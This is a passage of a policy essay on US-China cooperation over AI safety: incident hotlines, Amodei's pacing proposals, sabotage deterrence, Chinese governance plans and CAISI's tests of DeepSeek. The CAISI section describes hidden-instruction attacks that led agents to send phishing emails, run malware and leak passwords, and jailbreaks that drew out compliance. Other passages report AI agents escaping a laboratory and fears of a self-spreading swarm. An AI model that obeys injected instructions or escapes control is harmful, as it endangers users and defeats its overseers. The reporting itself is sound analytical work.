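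Yet these signatories are useful partly because they are close to power. After the Beijing and Shanghai dialogues, the scientists took their statements to senior Chinese officials. Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and one of the 24 Politburo members at the top of the Communist Party, though the official account does not specify which dangers they discussed. Huanqiu, a state-owned news site, reported the warning about losing control of AI to Chinese readers in Gu (2025), *“AI教父”辛顿,姚期智等科学家*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concludes from China's new AI safety association that concern about safety can spread between political systems and take different forms in each.

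The objection is strongest when applied to early warning. A Chinese professor can sign a statement about deceptive AI because his government tolerates such statements, but he may not be able to tell a foreign friend that a laboratory in Beijing has just lost control of a model. The dialogues are therefore good evidence of what Beijing will let its scientists say about AI in general, but they are a poor substitute for an official duty to report accidents.

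Since 2023, the evidence of danger has grown while US policy has moved away from cooperation, so evidence alone has clearly not been enough to make the United States cooperate. Bengio told Transformer that he becomes more optimistic about nations working together as the evidence builds up. Nine days after that interview appeared, the United States voted against the members of the UN's scientific panel, including him.

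The case for cooperation may have had a little more influence in Beijing. In July 2026 Xi publicly mentioned the risk of losing control of AI, the first time he is known to have done so, according to DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech. MIRI, which supports a global agreement, has collected similar remarks by other officials in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). But DigiChina warns that Chinese leaders may not mean the same thing by control as safety researchers do. An essay in the party's main theoretical journal, published a day before Xi spoke, used "human control" more broadly, to include preserving human judgment and power. A leader with that broader concern might not fund research on whether models deceive their testers.

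People seem to respond more to accidents than to reports. Altman began to talk about pacing development after his own company's agents had broken out, although scientists had warned of such behaviour for years. If governments learn the same way, the best argument for the dialogues is that they produce proposals that are ready when leaders suddenly want them. In 2024 the Venice signatories called for emergency agreements and plans for reporting incidents. Two years later, and two months after OpenAI's disclosure, the United States and China agreed to set up a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Nobody has shown that the scientists' proposal influenced that decision.

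## The case for competing hard and cooperating on a few risks

The direct line for AI incidents fits a third position, held by people who want the United States to stay ahead of China but still work with Beijing on a few dangers. They include Scott Bessent, Trump's treasury secretary, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a harsher version, in which each country threatens to sabotage the other's most dangerous AI projects.

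### When rivals can afford to cooperate

On this view, rivals should cooperate on a danger if both would lose from an accident and they can reduce the danger without giving away much of value. They should compete on everything else.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a laboratory in California and starts breaking into Chinese hospitals' computer systems. Beijing needs to know which systems the agent attacks and how to recognise it, but not how the company trained it. American officials can therefore send a useful warning that reveals little beyond an embarrassing failure. Sending it also serves their own interests, since Chinese officials might otherwise mistake the accident for a deliberate attack. Selling advanced chips to China fails the second condition, because the chips are what a rival wants.

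Deciding whether to share testing methods is harder. If American officials explain how they check whether a model helps people make pathogens, Chinese laboratories may release safer models. But a rival can learn from a detailed test which abilities American evaluators have seen. Officials could probably share the general method and keep the test questions secret.

In comments to VOA, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. A warning channel suits unexpected behaviour much better because, as Hinton pointed out, governments use cyberattacks against each other.

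This kind of cooperation needs less trust than a treaty. If China fails to send a warning, the United States is about as safe as it would have been without the channel, provided it has not relaxed its own defences.

### Bessent and the limits of the relationship

Bessent set out the administration's version on 10 November 2026, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the new dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Besides the incident channel, he expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He warned that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China. He said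 the aim on trade was "to de-risk, not to decouple".

None of this would slow American companies down. In September Bessent had said, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," and that nothing else would matter if China pulled away, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. He thinks the American lead makes talks possible. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that he told CNBC in May he did not expect any discussions if China were ahead. He added that the United States would put its best practices and values into the rules, "and then roll those out to the world". China has little reason to want a dialogue on those terms, so his November offer of an exchange was easier for it to accept.

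Analysts disagree about how much more the United States and China can cooperate. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the limit. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on AI.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thinks a working channel would require more. He told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that make large AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. The voluntary White House accord could not create the US reporting system by itself, and the administration has been reluctant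 to write the necessary rules.

Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on accidents that do serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. He also points to limits on how hard the United States can compete. He says in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* that Beijing could answer new American measures by restricting exports of rare earths, metals used in missiles and drones, and that American data centres need many Chinese components. Daniel Remler, who took part in the 2024 Geneva talks, told NDTV that leaders have to weigh AI against every other issue, from the war in Iran to rare earths. A deal on AI that serves both countries could therefore fail because of a dispute about something else.

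### Amodei's slower race

Amodei (2026) also wants to keep the American lead, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* he gives two reasons to slow the companies that hold it. The first is that AI has begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, which could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. The second is the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

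He doesn't propose to stop training models. He wants companies to take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives evaluators from outside ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
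3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can and with close attention to verification.

NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* summarises the four levels of agreement Amodei suggests for the third step. In the first two, the governments could ban especially dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, and require safety assessments before release. The more ambitious third and fourth levels would limit AI's ability to improve itself and, eventually, the overall pace of development. Amodei considers the first two more achievable because a country that secretly broke a general slowdown could change the balance of power.

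In the same essay, he asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted action against chip smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. NDTV quotes him as saying democracies should keep a lead "as large as possible".

These demands are compatible if chips decide who leads. Chhabra (2025), who had led the American side in Geneva and later joined Anthropic, told senators that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei argued in January 2026 that China was several years behind in mass-producing such chips, and that the critical period for powerful AI would probably fall within those years. A lead leaves time for safety work,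 and Amodei wrote in his September essay that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because cheaper Chinese models could take its customers. That is a reason to check the argument, though Anthropic would also lose something from pacing. The harder problem is that Amodei asks China to accept common limits while trying to keep it as far behind as possible. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He proposes that Washington threaten to restrict trade with China to get a deal that binds both countries.

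### Whether controls destroy trust

Beijing's first reaction to the essay supports the critics. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). A freelance policy adviser thought it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate while calling it a "grave danger", in a letter to Singapore's Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026).

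Some Chinese engineers share the distrust. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a widely read blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, who writes that he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply advanced AI openly and cheaply to everyone. He adds that slowing his own work would achieve nothing, because other companies would carry on. A proposal to keep China behind is unlikely to change his mind, though one man's blog isn't enough to establish what others at Chinese laboratories think.

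In what international relations scholars call the security dilemma, one country takes a step it considers defensive, its rival sees it as preparation for an attack, and the rival's response seems to confirm the first country's fears. The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* faults Amodei for ignoring this. American officials may see a chip ban as a way to buy time for safety, but Chinese officials can reasonably see it as an attempt to keep China weak.

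Amodei's defenders can point out that the two governments agreed to set up the incident channel less than two weeks after Beijing denounced the essay, with the main chip controls still in force. The same controls were in force when Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons. Lifting them might not win much goodwill, since NDTV reports that, to develop its own industry, Beijing has avoided the H200 chips that Trump was willing to sell.

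So controls don't prevent talks, at least on subjects where each side gains from a warning, but they may limit how far the talks can go. China gave up almost nothing in the agreements reached while controls were in place, whereas a limit on training would require it to give up its chance to catch up.

### A hotline in place of limits

A narrow agreement can also do harm if it satisfies people who would otherwise demand a stronger one. A hotline carries news of an accident after it has begun. It doesn't make a company test its model properly, and it may not help much if a system gets out of control within hours. Yet a president who had set one up could tell voters he had dealt with the danger. When Trump agreed to the channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times.

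Amodei's domestic plans face a similar criticism. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, he praised the White House for the hotline and proposed a law with a "waiting period" of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomed the idea but estimated that it would have little effect. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. If the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, the group's model gives a median delay of about two months in AI becoming able to do all AI research by itself, though Lifland says the uncertainty is high.

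He thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he concludes that the United States probably needs an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that Washington is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The two men disagree largely about how long it takes to make AI safe, and no one has reliable evidence on that.

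Supporters of the narrow channel reply that the alternative may be no agreement, which follows if McGuire is right about the relationship. They also see the channel as a start. Sisson expects no breakthroughs but thinks later agreements could build on a modest one. IFP, a Washington think tank that also wants to preserve American leadership in AI, recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI's abilities and to prepare ways of verifying limits. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests that auditors with wide access to the main companies in both countries could verify a slowdown without futuristic technology. That would extend Amodei's embedded evaluators to China.

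To tell whether the meetings are a first step or a substitute, observers can look at whether officials use them to prepare such checks. If after a year or two officials have only described their own policies to each other, the critics will have been right that the meetings are a substitute.

### Peace through the threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to restrain each other even without an agreement. Hendrycks directs the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. They call this theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

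The reasoning behind MAIM starts from the fear that one country will build AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental work and use it to dominate the rest. A rival that sees this coming would rather sabotage the project than submit. It could start with covert cyberattacks and, if they failed, bomb the data centres. Since each country knows that the other can do this, neither should make an aggressive bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that sabotage is relatively easy and that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

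Besides supporting deterrence, they argue that states should compete by using AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces, and should keep AI that could serve as a weapon away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Denying rogue actors such AI seems to meet the conditions for cooperation, because a biological attack could hurt both countries. But it might require limits on publishing the weights of powerful models. Beijing would then be giving up something it values, since China presents itself as a pioneer of open-source AI.

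MAIM also conflicts with Amodei's version of the middle position. He wants the largest possible lead, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect a very large lead to provoke an attack by a rival. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained such an advantage. The White House's stated goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance could look to Beijing like the aggressive bid that MAIM is meant to deter.

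The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on timing. Nuclear deterrence works because a country can still retaliate after an attack, so it can wait until it is sure. Sabotage has to come before the rival's project succeeds. Leaders would have to judge from incomplete intelligence whether a training run was an ordinary commercial product or the start of a bid for dominance, and those who feared being too late would want to strike early. The other side might not know whether a fire at its data centre was an accident or an attack. A missile strike on American or Chinese soil could start a war between two nuclear powers.

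Defenders of MAIM can reply that refusing to discuss the danger won't remove it. If governments would attack a threatening project anyway, they are safer when each knows what the other would consider threatening. Fear of sabotage might even persuade them to allow inspections they would otherwise refuse. These are good reasons to discuss thresholds and set up a hotline for explaining mysterious failures, but they don't make a strong case for relying on the threat of attack, because governments could agree to both measures without it.

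### Four questions that divide the positions

People who want to keep the lead, people who want wide cooperation and people who want only a few agreements can all accept that some AI accidents would cross borders. They part on four questions:

1. **Would China keep an agreement?** If it would cheat and could hide it, limits on training would mainly restrain the United States, while a warning channel would still be worth having.
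2. **Does joint safety research help a rival build stronger AI?** If the useful findings also make models more capable, the case for restricting scientific contact is much stronger.
3. **Does the US retreat make a dangerous race more likely?** Supporters of the retreat expect a secure lead to leave time for safety, while critics expect China to respond by speeding up.
4. **Can direct talks between Washington and Beijing do the work of wider cooperation?** If they can, the United States loses little by opposing the UN's efforts, but the two governments may be unable to supply the shared science and testing standards that larger groups produce.

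## What China proposes, and whether it would keep an agreement

Whether China would keep a safety agreement depends partly on what it would have to promise. Its leaders have said fairly openly that they want the United Nations to lead, developing countries to get access to AI, and the United States to stop withholding technology. They also say people must stay in control of AI, but they haven't offered to develop it more slowly.

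### Beijing's programme

China's fullest statement of its proposals is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), released in Shanghai three days after the White House published its own AI plan. In 13 points, China asks governments to "take the U.N. as the main channel", respect each other's sovereignty, and "reduce and remove technology barriers". It also asks them to help the Global South (mostly poorer countries outside Europe and North America) build data centres and develop AI suited to their own conditions. China supports the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue, both of which Washington later called an overreach.

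In the plan's tenth point, on safety, Beijing proposes that governments assess risks promptly, sort AI systems into tiers, build a system for testing them, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. Under help for developing countries, it also suggests "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", through which one country could accept another's test results. American and British evaluators work on much the same problem in the network of safety institutes, so there is some overlap to negotiate over.

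The plan has no definition of a dangerous model, no threshold at which a company must stop, and no way for one country to verify another's compliance. Beijing asks for the open flow only of "non-sensitive" technology and doesn't define the term. China could therefore accept the whole plan and still restrict its own exports, while citing the passage on barriers to object to American chip controls.

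Xi linked safety and chips at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, as Chinese officials had in Geneva in 2024. According to China Daily's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), he said that AI must always remain under human control and, in the same point, asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others. PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* connects this complaint to the American-led restrictions that keep some of the most advanced technology out of China. An American negotiator should expect Chinese officials to link the two subjects again.

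The best argument for Beijing's priorities is that a country without computers or trained engineers cannot test the AI it imports and has little say over rules that others write. Many governments believe this independently of China. When the General Assembly voted on the scientific panel in February 2026, Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries. According to the United Nations record, its delegate asked for international frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair role in shaping AI, and regretted that anyone had called a vote. China's request that the panel treat capacity-building as a "core issue" was close to the bloc's position.

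The same priorities help China, which sells networks, data centres and cheap models to these countries and would benefit more than any of them from an end to chip controls. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi presented AI mainly as a source of growth. He told business leaders that the region should "deepen cooperation in the digital economy and artificial intelligence", according to Gulf News' *Chinese President calls for stronger AI cooperation at APEC CEO Summit 2026* (2026). The next day, in *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, Xi (2026) asked the APEC leaders for an "open, fair, just and nondiscriminatory environment" for cooperation in science and technology. China had used almost the same words in its UN resolution two years earlier.

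### A new organisation in Shanghai

China has also founded its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement a year later. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai that will promote cooperation on AI and help govern the technology. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African states, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

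By November WAICO had 38 founding members. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first member to do so. Russia's government accepted it on 18 November, according to the Russian news site Vesti (2026). WAICO was still preparing to become fully operational that month, but delegates had begun to meet. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes a gathering in Beijing as WAICO's first summit, where one Iranian official proposed a department for AI ethics and another demanded affordable access to chips and models for every country.

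WAICO fits awkwardly with China's insistence on the UN as the main channel, because it sits outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) points out. Secretary-General Guterres does not seem to object. He attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of a governance initiative Xi proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The two bodies could well divide the work, with the UN holding debates and WAICO running projects. But China hosts WAICO and keeps the treaty's official records, so it will have much more influence over WAICO's agenda than over the UN's.

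So far that agenda is mostly about training and infrastructure. A separate Chinese action plan, issued at the July conference, covers eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. That could help a small country's regulator a good deal, but a thousand places a year is a modest offer from a government with China's resources to countries that hold most of the world's population.

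### No to a slowdown

In September 2026, Beijing rejected Amodei's call to pace frontier AI. He had also asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China, so Beijing might have rejected the call regardless of its views on pacing.

China's own plans suggest it would dislike a slowdown even on better terms. In the 2025 action plan, it calls for "bold experimentation" and faster construction of data centres. The United States has far more computing power, and a limit that froze computing power at current levels would preserve that gap. A Chinese leader who took the dangers of AI seriously could still refuse such a limit, or ask for more chips in return. No Chinese official has publicly said on what terms Beijing would accept one.

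### Rules that bind Chinese companies

At home, China regulates AI more than the United States does at the federal level. It has had binding rules on recommendation algorithms since 2022, and on synthetic media and public chatbots since 2023. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 directs the state to strengthen its monitoring of AI risks.

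The rules for chatbots show how this works. Before a company offers a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, it must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company must write at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of those. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95% of them.

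Many of the 31 risks concern politics, such as content that undermines state power or "core socialist values". Others, including discrimination and breaches of privacy, would be familiar to a European regulator. A company can pass without anyone checking whether its model could help build a pathogen or deceive its testers. The chatbot rules also exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so they wouldn't apply to a laboratory that used a very powerful model internally to do AI research.

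Chinese officials discuss the more extreme dangers of AI in the national AI Safety Governance Framework. A standards committee published the first version in 2024. The second, from September 2025, warns that AI could spread the knowledge needed for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that people could lose control of AI. The framework is guidance, so no company breaks the law by ignoring it. But it may indicate future rules, since Chinese regulators often turn guidance of this kind into standards and then into requirements.

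These rules are good evidence that Beijing can control its companies when it wants to. During the national university entrance examination in June 2025, several large Chinese AI companies switched off the features that answer questions from photographs, to prevent cheating. American companies would probably not all do the same within days of each other. The party would use that control to enforce a safety agreement only if it cared as much about dangerous capabilities as it does about exams and political speech.

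### What Chinese developers promise and publish

Chinese companies have made safety promises as well. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Zhipu AI, a Beijing company now also called Z.ai, and 15 other companies each agreed to publish a framework for managing severe risks, including the point at which they would stop developing a model. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a domestic set of commitments to test their models and maintain safety teams. These promises are voluntary, and Zhipu and some Western signatories of the Seoul agreement had not published their frameworks by the agreed deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025.

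State-backed researchers have done more of the work on frontier dangers. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework, and the laboratory tested models from several countries for seven dangers, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, deception and self-replication. It reported that none had crossed its red lines, though some had passed the lower thresholds at which it recommends stronger precautions. The method is public, so researchers elsewhere can examine it and dispute its thresholds.

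When *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model in September 2025, the company acknowledged that attackers could get round the safeguards and obtain, for example, plans for making explosives. It added that the model's better reasoning made such plans more practical. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model was about as safe as an older version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and safer with an external filter, which anyone who downloads the weights can leave out.

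### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

The US government published much harsher results in the same month. CAISI, the American testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models on its own computers, using the downloadable weights.

In one set of tests, the evaluators tried to hijack AI agents by giving them an ordinary task, such as handling email, and hiding malicious instructions in the material they would read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents built on the American models. In the simulation, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

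The evaluators also tried jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model ignores its safeguards. When they used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did.

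CAISI is not a neutral judge, because its instructions are to promote American dominance. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The comparison may also favour closed models, whose makers can add filters on their own servers, though one of the four American models was open. Neither problem easily explains a gap as large as 94% to 8%.

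In January 2025 a private test by researchers at the American company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania also found weak safeguards in R1, which blocked none of their 50 harmful prompts. But the attacks worked 96% of the time on Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's open model, and 86% of the time on GPT-4o. Weak safeguards were evidently common in both American and Chinese models of that generation.

Both tests are more than a year old, and the makers have since replaced the models tested. The results are also weak evidence of good or bad faith, because DeepSeek hadn't promised anyone a particular score. They are better evidence of priorities. In 2025 a leading Chinese laboratory could build a model that reasoned nearly as well as the American ones, but it put much less effort into making the model hard to misuse.

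### Military secrecy and dependent scientists

The most serious doubts are about the Chinese state's own conduct. China's armed forces publish very little about how they use AI or what limits they observe. The United States keeps most of its military AI secret too, but the Pentagon has a public directive on autonomous weapons, and Congress can question the officials who apply it.

When China has supported limits on autonomous weapons, it has defined those weapons narrowly. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, it said that to be unacceptable, a weapon had to be lethal, act without any human involvement, be impossible to switch off, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want a weapon that it couldn't switch off, so armies would give up almost nothing under such a ban. The paper is a reason to ask Chinese officials for exact definitions when they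 endorse "human control".

China has also become warier of joint statements on military AI. At a summit in The Hague in 2023, it endorsed a general call for responsible use. It did not endorse a more detailed document in Seoul the following year, though the United States did. Neither country signed the joint statement at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

Secrecy affects civilian AI as well, because of the party's power over scientists. A treaty with China would have to work largely without whistleblowers.

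### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

The closest precedent for an AI agreement is probably the agreement on commercial hacking that Xi made with President Barack Obama in September 2015. Each promised that his government would not hack, or knowingly support hacking, to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own companies. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage. It also set up regular talks between ministers and a hotline for complaints about how either side handled requests for help. The United States had charged five Chinese officers with commercial hacking in 2014 and was threatening sanctions at the time of the agreement.

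At first the agreement seemed to work. FireEye, an American security company, studied 262 intrusions by 72 groups it believed were based in China, and reported in *Redline Drawn* (2016) that intrusions had fallen sharply. However, the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents made their deal. FireEye thought that Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and American exposure of the hackers had contributed. It also suggested that the remaining groups had become more selective and harder to detect, in which case some of the improvement was only apparent.

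By 2018 American officials had concluded that China was breaking its promise. In November of that year Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. A month later the Justice Department charged two men with stealing data from dozens of companies in a campaign linked to China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusation. Relations had deteriorated badly by then, with a trade war under way, and Beijing may have decided it had less to lose by breaking the agreement.

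The wording made the dispute hard to settle because the United States had to prove both who had broken into a network and why, since stealing the same file for military purposes was allowed. An AI agreement that depended on intentions would have the same problem. A promise not to train a model in order to attack the other country would be nearly useless, while a requirement to tell the other country within a day if an agent escapes would at least be clear.

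China's record under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, is more encouraging in one respect. Scientists noticed in 2018 that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, were rising. Using measurements from South Korea and Japan, Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2019 that eastern China accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the increase. Beijing tightened enforcement against illegal producers, and by 2019 the region's emissions had returned to about their earlier level.

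In the CFC-11 case, factories had broken the rules, and the government acted after foreigners produced evidence that it couldn't easily dispute. China also gave up little under the ban, because substitutes for CFC-11 existed. With commercial hacking, by contrast, the state's own agencies were the suspects and had a lot to gain. An AI agreement could resemble either case, depending on whether it restrained a careless company or a project that the leadership valued.

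### Interest, capacity and good faith

China fairly clearly has an interest in avoiding some AI accidents. The Communist Party wants to control what chatbots say about its history, so it has good reason to fear a system that nobody controls. Like any government, it also has reason to keep biological weapons away from terrorists. China's support for the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel is consistent with these interests, although backing a report requires little of it. There is much less evidence that China wants to limit how powerful AI becomes, and it may have no such interest while it is behind the US.

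China could carry out some parts of an agreement better than others. The government can make a company register a model, withdraw a feature or open its offices to inspectors, probably faster than Washington could. It is less clear whether its regulators could recognise a dangerous frontier model, because the tests they require mainly measure other things. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests suggest that the technical skill exists, so the problem is more what officials tell people to measure. The CFC-11 case also shows that Beijing doesn't always know what happens in its provinces.

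China's good faith is the hardest to judge. On the hacking agreement, the American accusations are detailed and I see no comparable Chinese evidence against them, but attacks fell at first, so one can't simply say Beijing ignored its promise. Its behaviour seems to have depended on what it stood to gain or lose at the time. If so, an American president shouldn't rely on China's word where breaking it would be both valuable and easy to hide. He could rely on it rather more for warnings and common test methods, where China has less to gain by cheating.

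Chinese officials also have reason to wonder whether a deal with Trump would outlast his presidency. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran, which China had also signed, even though international inspectors said Iran was complying.

### Influence where the United States stepped back

Many critics of the US retreat expect China to fill the gap, but the votes only partly support this. China voted with the majority on the UN panel, as did America's European and Asian allies, who wanted the panel for their own reasons. Many governments support China's emphasis on capacity-building, but they already did in 2024, before the US retreat.

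WAICO's membership is better evidence, because joining an organisation takes more commitment than a vote. Persuading 37 other countries to sign within four months is a diplomatic success. Yet The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that no G7 or EU country was among the original 29. Several members, such as Russia, Iran and Cuba, were unlikely to join an American project instead. The briefing by Tanner and colleagues lists Kazakhstan among the new partners in Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, which it joined within about a month of joining WAICO. A country in its position can sign up with China without turning away from the United States.

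Chinese models have also spread quickly. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese developers accounted for 17% of open-model downloads from Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers. Microsoft, a competitor, estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 56% of the market in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. All three countries are in WAICO, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in any of them. DeepSeek also released R1 on the day Trump returned to office, before he had withdrawn the US from anything. Price, open weights and the absence of American competitors explain this growth better than diplomacy does.

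China could gain more from the US retreat by shaping how AI is tested, which is less visible work. At a UN technology summit in Geneva in July 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, started an international initiative to pool tests and benchmarks, as Tanner and colleagues record. Kenya is the only African member of the network of safety institutes. Regulators in Ethiopia or Cameroon, both founding members of WAICO, may well adopt Chinese tests because nobody has offered them others. If those tests resemble China's domestic ones, they will be much better at detecting output that breaks political rules than at detecting whether a model can deceive its testers.

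## Does joint safety research help a rival build stronger AI?

American scientists could help Chinese regulators write better tests for deception in AI models, but Chinese laboratories might use the same help to build stronger models. The risk depends mostly on what the scientists work on. The two countries can develop ways of checking each other's claims, or agree on what to report after an accident, without revealing much that would help a rival. Joint work on making models follow instructions, or on testing what they know about weapons, can reveal much more.

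### Four ways to lose from a joint project

The usual advice to scientists is to check who a foreign partner is and whether anyone could misuse the results. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, ask instead what a rival could gain from each kind of AI safety research. They describe four risks:

1. The work makes AI more capable everywhere, for instance because a safer model is also easier to deploy.
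2. The rival gains more than its partner, either from the results or from the experts and computers it gets to use.
3. The partners have to share secrets. Researchers who study whether AI could attack a country's power grid need to know the grid's defences.
4. One partner uses the project to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

A government that leads in AI will worry most that its rival will gain more from joint safety research than it does. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast should worry about any research that makes it more capable, and so might oppose some domestic safety research too.

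A country can benefit from sharing some safety technology with a rival. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Americans stood to gain from safer Soviet bombs, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. The equivalent for AI might be a technique that reliably stops a system from copying itself without permission. The United States would be safer if Chinese laboratories used it too, and could share it safely if the explanation didn't reveal how the best American models work.

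### Why some areas are safer than others

Bucknall and colleagues consider these risks in research on verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluation. They judge the first two easier for rivals to work on together, but they don't tell governments to avoid the other two.

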